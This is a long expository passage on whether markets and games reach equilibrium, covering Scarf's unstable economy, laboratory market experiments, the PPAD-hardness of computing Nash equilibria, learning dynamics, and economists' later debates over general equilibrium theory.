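Scarf found an economy with only one equilibrium, which tâtonnement never reaches unless it starts there. Goeree and Lindsay (2016), in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*, present it with apples, bananas and coconuts. There are equal numbers of three types of consumer:

- Apple owners have one apple each and want apples and bananas in equal amounts.
- Banana owners have one banana each and want bananas and coconuts in equal amounts.
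- Coconut owners have one coconut each and want coconuts and apples in equal amounts.

A consumer's utility is the smaller of the two quantities they want, so an extra apple is useless without an extra banana to go with it. Let an apple cost a and a banana cost b, and fix the price of a coconut at 1. An apple owner has an income of a and spends it on equal amounts of apples and bananas, which comes to a/(a + b) of each. They therefore sell b/(a + b) of their apple. A coconut owner buys 1/(1 + a) of an apple. For each consumer of each type, excess demand for apples is

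1/(1 + a) − b/(a + b) = a(1 − b) / ((1 + a)(a + b)),

and excess demand for bananas is

a/(a + b) − 1/(1 + b) = b(a − 1) / ((1 + b)(a + b)).

Both are zero only when a = b = 1, so the equilibrium is unique. The problem is that each price responds to an error in the other price. Apples are short exactly when bananas cost less than coconuts, regardless of what apples cost, and bananas are short exactly when apples cost more than coconuts.

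Suppose that an apple costs 2, twice its equilibrium price, and the other two goods cost 1. Coconut owners cut back to 1/3 of an apple each. But the high price has made apple owners richer, so each needs to sell only 1/3 of an apple to pay for the bananas they want. Excess demand for apples is therefore zero despite the high price, and the auctioneer leaves the price alone. Meanwhile, each apple owner wants 2/3 of a banana and each banana owner sells only 1/2, so bananas are short by 1/6. The auctioneer raises the price of bananas, even though it was already at its equilibrium level.

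Once bananas cost more than coconuts, apples are in surplus and their price starts to fall. By the time it reaches 1, the price of bananas has risen to 2. The table shows four points that prices pass through in order before returning to the first.

| Apple price | Banana price | Excess demand for apples | Excess demand for bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 2 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 1 | 0 | −0.28 |
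| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

To prove that prices circle for ever, consider the quantity

Q = ab·exp(−(a² + b²)/2).

The logarithm of Q changes at the rate (1/a − a)·da/dt + (1/b − b)·db/dt. If we replace da/dt and db/dt with the two excess demands, the first term becomes (1 − a)(1 − b)/(a + b) and the second becomes the same expression with a minus sign. The terms cancel, so Q never changes. Q reaches its maximum, about 0.368, only at the equilibrium. At all four points in the table it is about 0.164, so prices that start at one of these points go round the closed curve on which Q has that value and never reach the equilibrium.

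Scarf's own proof lets all three prices move. Tâtonnement then keeps both the product of the prices and the sum of their squares constant. If the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 when the prices are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

Scarf showed that markets can be unstable even without the extreme assumption that people refuse to substitute bananas for apples at any price. Suppose a 1% change in relative prices shifts the proportions in which people consume two goods by a third of 1%. Suppose also that at equal prices each consumer wants four units of the good they own for each unit of the good they buy. Equal prices are still the only equilibrium, but prices that start nearby now move away from it and keep oscillating. Small changes in tastes or endowments don't restore convergence. Scarf concluded that instability was probably fairly common, though it was hard to say exactly which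 markets are unstable.

The later Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem implies that excess demand can be almost any function, so under tâtonnement prices can follow almost any path, including chaotic ones. Ackerman also describes how the mathematician Donald Saari showed in 1992 that tâtonnement can behave arbitrarily badly in an economy with n goods even if every part of it with fewer goods meets conditions that guarantee stability, so adding one good can destabilise a market that used to converge.

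Scarf suggested several ways to interpret the examples. Real markets might be unstable, which might help explain business cycles, or real tastes and endowments might be less varied than in the examples. Tâtonnement might also be the wrong rule, since it is meant to describe a process in time but the model has no saving or interest. Theorists mostly pursued this last suggestion, looking for better rules.

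### Smale's process and the information it needs

In 1976 the mathematician Stephen Smale proposed a rule based on Newton's method for solving equations. Fix one price, and let ∇z be the matrix that shows how excess demand for each remaining good responds to each remaining price. Smale's rule is

dp/dt = −(∇z(p))⁻¹ z(p).

Excess demand then changes at the rate ∇z·dp/dt = −z, so every shortage and surplus shrinks at the same proportional rate, to e⁻ᵗ times its original size after time t. This works as long as the matrix ∇z is invertible, which it always is in Scarf's economy, and Smale had a more general form for economies in which it isn't. Goeree and Lindsay note that the argument can also prove, without the usual fixed-point theorems, that an equilibrium exists.

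In Scarf's economy at prices 2, 1 and 1, only bananas are short. Smale's rule leaves their price unchanged and lowers the price of apples, because the matrix shows that the price of apples causes the shortage. The price of apples then falls steadily to 1.

Smale's process requires someone to know the matrix of derivatives. In an economy with 1,001 goods, tâtonnement needs 1,000 excess demands at each moment. Smale's process needs those and a million derivatives, including the effect of the price of plane tickets on the demand for beans. In tâtonnement, whoever sets the price of beans needs to know only whether beans are in short supply. Ackerman objects that there is also no apparent economic reason for prices to move as Smale's process requires.

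*Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari, 1978) showed that this requirement "cannot be substantially reduced" for any price mechanism that always converges. *Iterative Price Mechanisms* (Saari, 1985) considered rules that change prices in steps rather than continuously. It showed that if such a rule uses only a finite amount of information about excess demand, it fails to find an equilibrium in some exchange economies, even with only two goods.

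With two goods, tâtonnement always converges if prices move continuously, but it can fail if they move in steps. Suppose the auctioneer changes the price of beans once a day, by h times the excess demand, and that near an equilibrium excess demand falls by k kilos for each unit the price rises. Each day, the gap between the price and its equilibrium value is then multiplied by about 1 − hk. If hk is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. However small h is, there is an economy in which k is large enough for this to happen.

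The auctioneer could measure k and choose h accordingly, roughly as Newton's method does, but Newton's method can overshoot too. In Scarf's economy, if apples cost 4 and the other goods 1, a full Newton step would set the price of apples at −3.5. Ackerman explains that Saari's result covers rules that use any fixed number of past periods and any fixed number of derivatives of excess demand, and that the failures occur over whole ranges of starting points, not just at a few.

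These theorems concern a single rule that has to work in every economy. A simple rule can still work in a particular class of economies, as tâtonnement does when all goods are gross substitutes, but someone then has to establish that the economy belongs to that class.

### Trading before prices settle

Under tâtonnement, people also cannot trade until all markets clear, so in Scarf's economy nobody would ever trade. Real people buy and sell at whatever prices they find. In 1962 Frank Hahn and Takashi Negishi studied a process in which the auctioneer still sets the prices but people trade at each price list before it changes. They assumed that people trade until no market has both unsatisfied buyers and unsatisfied sellers. If bananas are short, for example, some people may still want to buy more, but nobody has any left that they want to sell.

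This assumption makes the process converge. Someone who still wants to buy bananas sees their price rise, and someone who still wants to sell apples sees their price fall. Everyone's best affordable bundle therefore keeps getting worse. It can't become worse than what they already hold, so the decline must level off.

The economy then settles at an equilibrium, but usually not the one a theorist would calculate from what people owned at the start. Each trade at a non-equilibrium price makes some people richer and others poorer, which changes demand and therefore the equilibrium. Predicting the final prices would require knowing who traded what along the way, and at which prices.

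Hahn and Negishi's consumers are also rather naive. They act as if current prices will last and all their planned trades will go through, however often this turns out to be false. Franklin Fisher tried to drop this assumption in *Disequilibrium Foundations of Equilibrium Economics* (1983). In that theory, people know that markets are out of equilibrium, form expectations, and act on opportunities they think they see. Fisher proved convergence under an assumption called "no favorable surprise", which means people never come across an opportunity better than those they had already allowed for. The proof doesn't apply if favorable surprises keep arriving, as they do when people keep inventing things. Even without such surprises, the final state depends on the path the economy takes and need not be a competitive equilibrium.

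Economists are still working on this problem. In *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023) object that the Walrasian approach leaves out the trading that might lead people to equilibrium prices, and propose a model in which agents buy and sell directly.

### Simple markets in the laboratory

Experimenters kept observing convergence even as theorists struggled to prove it. Since the 1960s, Vernon Smith and many others have run markets in which volunteers trade for real money. Most use the continuous double auction, as many financial and commodity exchanges do. Anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any time, and trades occur when two offers match. The experimenter sets what each unit is worth to each participant and can therefore calculate the equilibrium, but participants know only their own values. After several rounds, prices are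 usually close to equilibrium and participants collect nearly all the possible gains from trade.

This finding is robust. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments in which earnings at the equilibrium were extremely unequal. Prices still converged when everyone knew everyone else's values and costs, but they consistently missed the equilibrium when participants had market power. In *Market Dynamics in Edgeworth Exchange*, Gjerstad (2004) found sharp convergence when people traded two goods they already owned. Most of the adjustment took place within trading periods rather than between them.

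None of this contradicts Scarf. Most of these experiments had one market, and tâtonnement also converges when there is only one relative price. Scarf's economy is a harder test because it has a unique equilibrium that tâtonnement can't reach.

### Scarf's economy in the laboratory

In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), Anderson, Plott and colleagues ran double auctions in versions of Scarf's economy. Masayoshi Hirota had shown that prices under tâtonnement can circle or converge, depending on who owns what. Average prices in the experiments circled in the predicted direction where tâtonnement predicts circling, and converged where it predicts convergence. This is striking because participants set the prices themselves, without an auctioneer, and traded throughout.

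Goeree and Lindsay repeated the experiment with six groups of 15 people, five of each type. One type started each period with 10 units of good A, another with 20 units of good B, and the third with 400 units of cash, which took the place of coconuts. After each four-minute period, participants earned money based on what they held, and their endowments were reset. The equilibrium prices were 40 for A and 20 for B. Five groups played 15 periods, and a computer crash stopped the sixth after 10.

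Prices circled the equilibrium in all six groups, and in 79 of 85 periods they moved round it in the direction that tâtonnement predicts. Of 170 changes in a good's average price, 131 had the same sign as excess demand for that good. In the last seven periods of each group, prices were never close to equilibrium, even though the participants had played the same market many times.

Because the market failed to converge, participants earned only 77% of the total that they would have earned at equilibrium. This is a poor result, because they would have earned about 67% in this economy even if prices had been completely wrong. Earnings were also very unequal. The owners of A received 51% of the total and the owners of B only 21%, although each type would have received a third at equilibrium.

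Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence and convergence in Scarf cycle environments*, chose preferences and endowments that would make prices spiral outwards under tâtonnement. They ran six sessions at the California Institute of Technology in 2002 and 2003, with 9 to 18 participants each. The theory predicted a clockwise spiral in three sessions and a counterclockwise one in the other three. The equilibrium prices were again 40 and 20. In all but one session, participants first practised at a price of 25 for both goods.

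On average, prices moved away from equilibrium, from a distance of about 18 units for the first trades to 37 for the last. The trend was positive in all six sessions but statistically significant in only two of them individually, so the evidence for an outward spiral comes mainly from the pooled data. Participants earned about 75% of what they would have earned at equilibrium. Lack of time doesn't explain the shortfall, because in about two thirds of the periods nobody traded in the last minute. Trading stopped while people still held goods that were worthless to them but useful to others.

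The experiments therefore support part of the theory that economists had hoped to use to justify equilibrium. Prices rise when goods are short and fall when they are in surplus, but in these economies those adjustments keep prices away from equilibrium. Gillen and colleagues also mention simulations by Herbert Gintis, in which a similar economy reached equilibrium when traders knew only their own private prices. Gintis conjectured that a public price causes the instability by coordinating everyone's behaviour.

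### A market that does converge

Goeree and Lindsay then designed a market that would stabilise Scarf's economy. They show that changing the size of the price steps wouldn't have been enough, because prices also fail to converge if an auctioneer raises them by a fixed amount when a good is in short supply, lowers them by a fixed amount when it is in surplus, or does both.

In their "schedule market", each participant fills in a table with the quantity they want at each of a range of prices, rather than making offers at a single price. A computer adds up the tables and calculates the prices at which all markets clear, and everyone trades once, at those prices. The idea comes from Smale's process, which requires information about how demand changes with prices. The tables provide this information, which a double auction doesn't collect. The method of calculation also matters, because applying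 tâtonnement to the same tables would produce the same circles as before.

The software accepted only tables in which people want no more of a good when its price rises but spend more on it. These restrictions still let participants in Scarf's economy express their true preferences, and they allow at most one set of prices at which goods change hands and all markets clear. Goeree and Lindsay proved that reporting one's true demand is a weakly dominant strategy, which means that no other permitted table gives a better result, whatever the others submit. They still thought an experiment was necessary because people in earlier experiments had often failed to play such strategies.

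Another six groups of 15 people tried the schedule market, with the same preferences and endowments as in the double auctions.

| | Double auction | Schedule market |
|---|---|---|
| Price pattern | Circles round the equilibrium | Close to equilibrium from the first period |
| Share of maximum earnings achieved | 77% | 95% |
| Division of earnings among owners of A, B and cash | 51%, 21%, 28% | 32%, 36%, 31% |

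Average prices were 40.6 for A and 22.2 for B. One group did worse than the others, with an average price of 28.2 for B. All six groups achieved a larger share of maximum earnings than any double auction group did.

Electricity markets and treasury auctions already let traders submit schedules, and the New York Stock Exchange has used them to set opening prices. But schedules were easy to write in the experiment because each participant wanted to buy only one good and paid for it with another, so their demand depended on a single relative price and fitted into one short table. If demand depends on the prices of six goods, and each could have ten prices, a complete table has a million rows.

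## Can an equilibrium that exists be computed or learned?

The schedule market worked because a computer could calculate equilibrium prices from a few short tables. But there is strong evidence that no fast method finds an equilibrium in every game. Simple learning rules also fail in some games, although both fast methods and learning rules work in several important classes of games.

### Walking to a fixed point

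A proof of Brouwer's theorem by contradiction doesn't show where the fixed point is, but a proof based on a 1928 lemma by Emanuel Sperner contains a search procedure. Suppose the prices of apples, bananas and coconuts add up to one, and a continuous function f turns any such prices into new ones that also add up to one. The possible price lists form a triangle. We can cut it into many small triangles and label each corner with the initial (A, B or C) of a good that has a positive price there and whose price f doesn't raise. Such a good always exists, because raising every positive price would push the total above one.

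The corners of a small triangle with all three labels are almost fixed points. At one corner f doesn't raise the price of apples, at another it doesn't raise the price of bananas, and at the third it doesn't raise the price of coconuts. The corners are close together and f has no jumps, so f barely raises any price at any corner. Since prices add up to one, it barely lowers any either.

To find such a triangle, we can treat the small triangles as rooms and every side that runs from an A to a B as a door. A room labelled A, B and C has one door, a room with only A's and B's has two, and all other rooms have none. The only doors to the outside are on the edge where coconuts are free, and their number is odd because the labels on that edge start at A and end at B. Someone who enters through one of these doors and keeps walking can't return to a room they have already left, because it would need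 a third door. They must therefore either reach a room with all three labels or come back out through another outside door. Walks that come back out use up the outside doors in pairs, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a room with all three labels.

The walk may be impractically long. Cutting each edge into ten pieces gives 100 rooms with three goods but 10^1000 rooms with 1,001 goods, and the proof does not rule out a walk through a large share of them.

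### PPAD

The complexity class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, consists of search problems that have a solution for the same reason that this walk must end. In its defining problem, End of Line, there are 2ⁿ rooms, each numbered with n binary digits. A short program takes the number of any room and returns the numbers of the next room and the previous room, if they exist. You start in a room with a next room but no previous one, and have to find another room where a line begins or ends.

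Such a room exists because a line that starts somewhere and never revisits a room must stop. But if n = 100, the room could be about 10^30 rooms away, and a computer that visits a billion rooms a second would need 40 trillion years to reach it. A faster method would have to analyse the program to find a shortcut.

A problem belongs to PPAD if one can efficiently translate it into End of Line. It is PPAD-complete if one can also efficiently translate End of Line into it. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. "Fast" here means polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm, so "P = PPAD" would mean that every problem in PPAD has one.

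Computer scientists needed a new class because the usual test of hardness, NP-completeness, doesn't fit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that NP is a class of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. However, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

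### Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and published the full proof in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009). Others soon extended the result to three players, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two.

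The proofs turn a computer circuit into a game. The probability that a player chooses 1 rather than 0 represents the value on a wire. A player who is rewarded for doing the opposite of another player acts as a NOT gate, and other payoffs produce other gates. According to Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), every equilibrium of the two-player game effectively simulates the circuits of an End of Line problem gate by gate. So anyone who finds an equilibrium can read off the end of a line.

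Finding equilibrium prices in a market can also be PPAD-hard. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) cites a proof that two-player games can be encoded as economies in which people want goods in fixed proportions, as they do in Scarf's. The problem is also PPAD-hard in some markets where utility is a sum of separate terms for each good.

All this makes a fast general algorithm unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody has proved that P and PPAD differ. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

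Hardness results also concern only the worst case. If P ≠ PPAD, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on infinitely many two-player games, but these could all be games of no practical interest. NP-complete problems are an encouraging precedent. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that modern software solves or closely approximates many practical instances of them.

Even so, the result undermines a common defence of equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it. Daskalakis and colleagues opened a 2009 article in *Communications of the ACM* by asking how long this takes. If players always reached an equilibrium quickly by following simple rules, a computer could find one quickly by simulating them. Aaronson argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets should think PPAD-completeness matters too.

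### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Approximate equilibria may be easier to compute than exact ones. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² actions. A computer can therefore find one by trying all the combinations, which takes about N^((log N)/ε²) steps. For a fixed ε, this is much faster than exponential time but slower than polynomial time, and halving ε quadruples the exponent.

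AI systems helped produce several new results on this question in 2026. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to show that the 2003 algorithm is essentially the best possible, given two conjectures. The first is that solving End of Line takes roughly exponential time. The second, PCP for PPAD, implies that even finding strategies that are nearly optimal for nearly all players is PPAD-hard in games where each player has two actions and interacts with only three others.

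An unreleased OpenAI model proved the second conjecture within weeks, in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Theorems that relied on the conjecture now need only P ≠ PPAD. One of them, in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), shows that even prices with a fixed margin of error are hard to find in markets that use artificial money to assign things such as school places.

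Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also used AI to help find the main proof in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. The best polynomial-time algorithms guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. They show that, if End of Line takes roughly exponential time, such guarantees must become almost worthless as players are added. For any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm always succeeds, while every set of strategies meets ε = 1. AI-written papers refuted a similar assumption about the NP-complete problem 3-SAT in 2026, but the speedups they found are too small to contradict the assumption about End of Line.

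### Players who chase each other

Learning can fail even when the equilibrium is obvious. In a game where one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it, the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies has this form: if the players choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, the expected payoff is proportional to xy.

In gradient play, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest. With step size 0.1, the new values are

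x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x.

The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

x′² + y′² = (1 + 0.1²)(x² + y²) = 1.01(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step, wherever the players start. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and each circle takes them about 37% further from it. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't reverse it. As in Scarf's economy, each variable responds only to the error in the other.

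### Learning without knowing other people's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether a better rule could work in general. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on other players' payoff functions. The definition covers nearly every natural model of learning, including gradient play, and doesn't require players to be rational or even to try to improve their payoffs.

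Hart and Mas-Colell consider continuous-time rules that are smooth functions of the current strategies. They look only at games with a single equilibrium, which should be the easiest case. A rule converges, in their sense, if play approaches the equilibrium from every starting point and small deviations from it die out exponentially. They prove that, for some games, no uncoupled rule converges in every game in a neighbourhood of that game, however small the neighbourhood.

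One of their examples has three players, who each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2. A small change in player 3's payoffs changes only player 1's equilibrium probability of heads, to some y near 1/2, because that probability must make player 3 indifferent between heads and tails.

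Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in all these games. In the altered game, player 1 must stay still at the equilibrium, (y, 1/2, 1/2). Player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay still at that point in the original game. So when the other two are at 1/2, player 1 never corrects a small error of their own. The same is true of players 2 and 3. The matrix that describes how small deviations evolve therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues, which are the growth rates of deviations, add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, which they would need for every deviation to die out.

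The theorem still allows some rules to converge. A rule that uses every player's payoffs can move directly to an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, your own payoffs tell you the other player's, and uncoupled rules can converge. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can also reach a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, in any game that has one. No simpler rule works in every such game, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a simpler rule that works in all but an exponentially small fraction of them when there are many players. This result is less reassuring for a training scheme than for a game drawn at random, because a training scheme is designed and may have unusual payoffs.

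### The 2023 impossibility theorem

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled. It defines game dynamics as any continuous, deterministic rule that gives the players' next strategies from their current ones and never moves play away from a Nash equilibrium. The dynamics are "Nash convergent" if there is a continuous score that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The paper proves that some games have no Nash-convergent dynamics, in either continuous or discrete time.

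Their example has two players with three strategies each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all mixed strategies has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point without leaving the set. But one can't do this inside a thin tube around the loop. If play from every starting point flowed into the tube, the flow would carry every stage of the shrinking loop into the tube, which contradicts this.

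Games with a loop of equilibria are degenerate, meaning they depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that every nondegenerate game has Nash-convergent dynamics. Their construction picks one equilibrium and moves play straight toward it, slowing to a stop at any equilibrium on the way. They also extend the impossibility result to ε-equilibria in a set of games that isn't negligibly small, but only by assuming that play stops at every ε-equilibrium. None of these results covers random rules.

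Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2023 paper, have since argued that the real obstacle is computation. Moving straight toward an equilibrium works even in the degenerate game if the score doesn't have to be constant on connected equilibria. But the first step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so computing even that one step must be as hard as finding an equilibrium.

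They conjecture that this is unavoidable: if every game had convergent dynamics whose individual steps were easy to compute, then P = PPAD. The hardness of finding equilibria doesn't prove the conjecture, because dynamics with easy steps might need exponentially many steps to converge. Biggar and colleagues proved that the steps and a score that tracks progress can't both be easy to compute unless PPAD equals CLS, a class it contains, and most experts doubt that the two are equal. The full conjecture is open, and they also showed that the usual kind of proof, which treats the dynamics as a black box, is unlikely to settle it.

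### What players can learn

Players can reach a weaker kind of equilibrium quickly. Your regret after T rounds is how much more you would have earned by playing the same action in every round, choosing the best such action in hindsight and leaving everyone else's moves unchanged. A no-regret algorithm makes average regret per round approach zero whatever the others do. Multiplicative weights, for example, does this by shifting probability towards actions that would have done well. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are N actions, it can keep average regret below √(ln N / (2T)). With 1,000 actions, 35,000 rounds are enough to bring it below 0.01.

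A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. In any finite game, if every player's average regret is at most ε, the distribution of their past joint actions meets this condition to within ε, because the two requirements are the same inequality.

The record need not be a Nash equilibrium. The two people who earn 2 each if they meet at A and 1 each if they meet at B could alternate between the two places, earning 1.5 each on average. Against the other's alternating choices, always choosing A would have earned an average of 1 and always choosing B 0.5, so neither has any regret. But their choices are perfectly correlated, whereas in a Nash equilibrium players randomise independently.

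Some classes of games offer more:

- In two-player zero-sum games, if both players have average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. A computer can also find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time by linear programming.
- In potential games, a single function rises whenever any player improves their own payoff by changing strategy. If players take turns to improve, a finite game must therefore reach a pure equilibrium, though it may take very many steps.

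### The average and the last iterate

An algorithm converges on average if the average of all strategies played so far approaches equilibrium. It converges in the last iterate if the current strategies approach it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that averages can converge while day-to-day play cycles, diverges or is chaotic.

The game xy shows the difference. If the players move in turn, with y responding to the new value of x, they go around a nearly circular curve forever. With a step size of 0.1, each change in x is −0.1 times the current y, so the sum of all y values is ten times the total fall in x. That fall stays bounded, so the average y approaches zero, and the average x does too. A third rule, optimistic gradient play, uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one to roughly account for the opponent's next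 move. The table compares the three rules after 1,000 steps of this size from x = 1, y = 0.

| Rule | Current distance from equilibrium | Distance of the average from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 145 | 1.4 |
| Players move in turn | about 1 | below 0.02 |
| Optimistic | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The difference matters for a trained model because training normally ends with one set of weights, the last iterate. Suppose a model learns matching pennies by playing against another model, and chooses heads half the time on average over training. If it is choosing heads 90% of the time when training stops, an opponent who notices can win 90% of the games. A developer could reproduce the average strategy by saving copies of the model throughout training and picking one at random for each game. Averaging the weights generally doesn't reproduce it, because a neural network's behaviour is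 not a linear function of its weights.

Theorists have made rapid progress on last-iterate convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to turn an algorithm that converges on average into one that converges in the last iterate. It works when each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy and in the joint strategy of the others, as in all two-player games with finitely many actions. Players run the original algorithm in the background and play the running average of its strategies. Because payoffs are linear, the players can work out what feedback the original algorithm would have received.

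Convergence is slower if players see only the payoff of the action they took. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) proves a rate at which cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds. The first such result, in 2023, required 100 million times as many. With fuller feedback, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends much faster convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, to a class of games with conflicting interests. In all these settings, payoffs are linear in whatever each player adjusts. The proofs don't carry over to two neural networks trained against each other, because payoffs aren't linear in the networks' weights.

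## What did economists do with existence theorems afterwards?

By the mid-1970s, economists knew that the standard assumptions guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique or that prices will reach it. Over the following decades, some declared equilibrium theory dead, others defended it on narrower grounds, and many went on using it much as before.

### The obituaries

Economists reacted slowly. Scarf published the unstable economy in 1960, and the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem was complete by 1974, but Katzner (2004), in *The Current Non-Status of General Equilibrium Theory*, dates the collapse of interest among microeconomists to the late 1980s. He singles out Alan Kirman's 1989 article "The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". Kirman claimed that economists still couldn't explain how a competitive economy arrives at its prices,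 and that general equilibrium theory, which studies all markets at once, offered little hope of an explanation. In a passage quoted by Ackerman, Kirman blamed the tradition of treating people as acting independently. That independence lets theorists choose each consumer freely when they construct an economy to match a given excess demand function.

S. Abu Turab Rizvi wrote in 1998 that the research programme "has finally run out of gas". Hands (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Walrasian General Equilibrium Theory*, attributes this view to a growing number of economists. Rizvi also defended the theorem's importance against the objection that it relies on an odd mixture of consumers. In a passage that Vienneau (2013) reproduces, Rizvi cites Kirman and Koch's result in reply and calls the exception, preferences that are both identical and homothetic, "an extremely special situation". Rizvi returned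 to the theorem and its aftermath in *The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu Results after Thirty Years* (2006).

Ackerman thought economists had lived under general equilibrium theory for so long that they needed more than one reminder that it had failed, and compared it to General Franco, whose death an American comedy show kept announcing long afterwards. But Ackerman accepted that real markets usually clear and prices usually change gradually. If the model can't explain this, the explanation may lie outside it, in institutions, habits and political constraints.

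Milton Friedman, the best-known economist of the free-market Chicago School, drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. Franklin Fisher recalled that Friedman thought the study of stability unimportant because the economy is obviously stable (repeated in Vilks 2026, *The Late and Tragic Triumph of an Economic Myth*). The disagreement matters for policy because, if Ackerman is right, a government that removes institutions to make its economy more like the model could also remove what keeps the economy stable.

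Katzner thinks abandoning the theory was a mistake, partly because economists have no other widely shared language for discussing the economy as a whole. Kirman wanted an explanation of prices that starts from individual behaviour and doesn't assume any special form of utility. Katzner suggests that this may be too much to ask, since economists can explain how prices reach equilibrium if, for example, all goods are gross substitutes. But a special case helps only if real economies resemble it, and Katzner doubts that economists can test the model's assumptions at all. If a household's purchases in two different years look inconsistent, its tastes may have changed in between.

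### Is it enough to study equilibrium?

Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green gave a more modest defence in their 1995 graduate textbook, *Microeconomic Theory*. After proving the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, they write that the equations of equilibrium are the centre of economics, whereas physics and ecology put more emphasis on laws of change. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *General Equilibrium Theory* quotes their remark on the same page that economists are good at recognising an equilibrium, "or so we hope", but poor at predicting what an economy will do outside one.

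This describes the profession fairly, but it doesn't justify how economists use equilibrium to give advice. As Ackerman points out, anyone who recommends a policy because its equilibrium is efficient assumes that the economy will reach that equilibrium and stay near it long enough to matter.

Deirdre McCloskey complained in 1994 that general equilibrium theorems are purely qualitative and don't relate to "anything an economist would actually want to know". For example, no existence theorem can help a government work out whether a steel tariff would cost households £5 a year or £500. Ackerman replies that applied economists still need some theory to produce their numbers, and that many of them use general equilibrium. McCloskey's complaint is fair about measurement, but some influential claims about markets are qualitative too, and a qualitative theorem can help to test them.

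### Hahn's defence

Frank Hahn used general equilibrium theory in this way, though he knew it had gaps. In 1970 he saw "something scandalous" in so many people refining the analysis of economic states without giving any reason to expect them to occur. In a lecture in Prague soon after the fall of communism, published in German as *Die Bedeutung der Allgemeinen Gleichgewichtstheorie für die Transformation zentral geplanter Ökonomien* (Hahn, 1994), he explained what the existence theorem was for. It shows that, under certain assumptions, it is logically possible for self-interested people coordinated only by prices to all carry out their plans at once. This doesn't directly establish anything about real economies, but it gives anyone who claims that real markets work this way a list of assumptions to defend.

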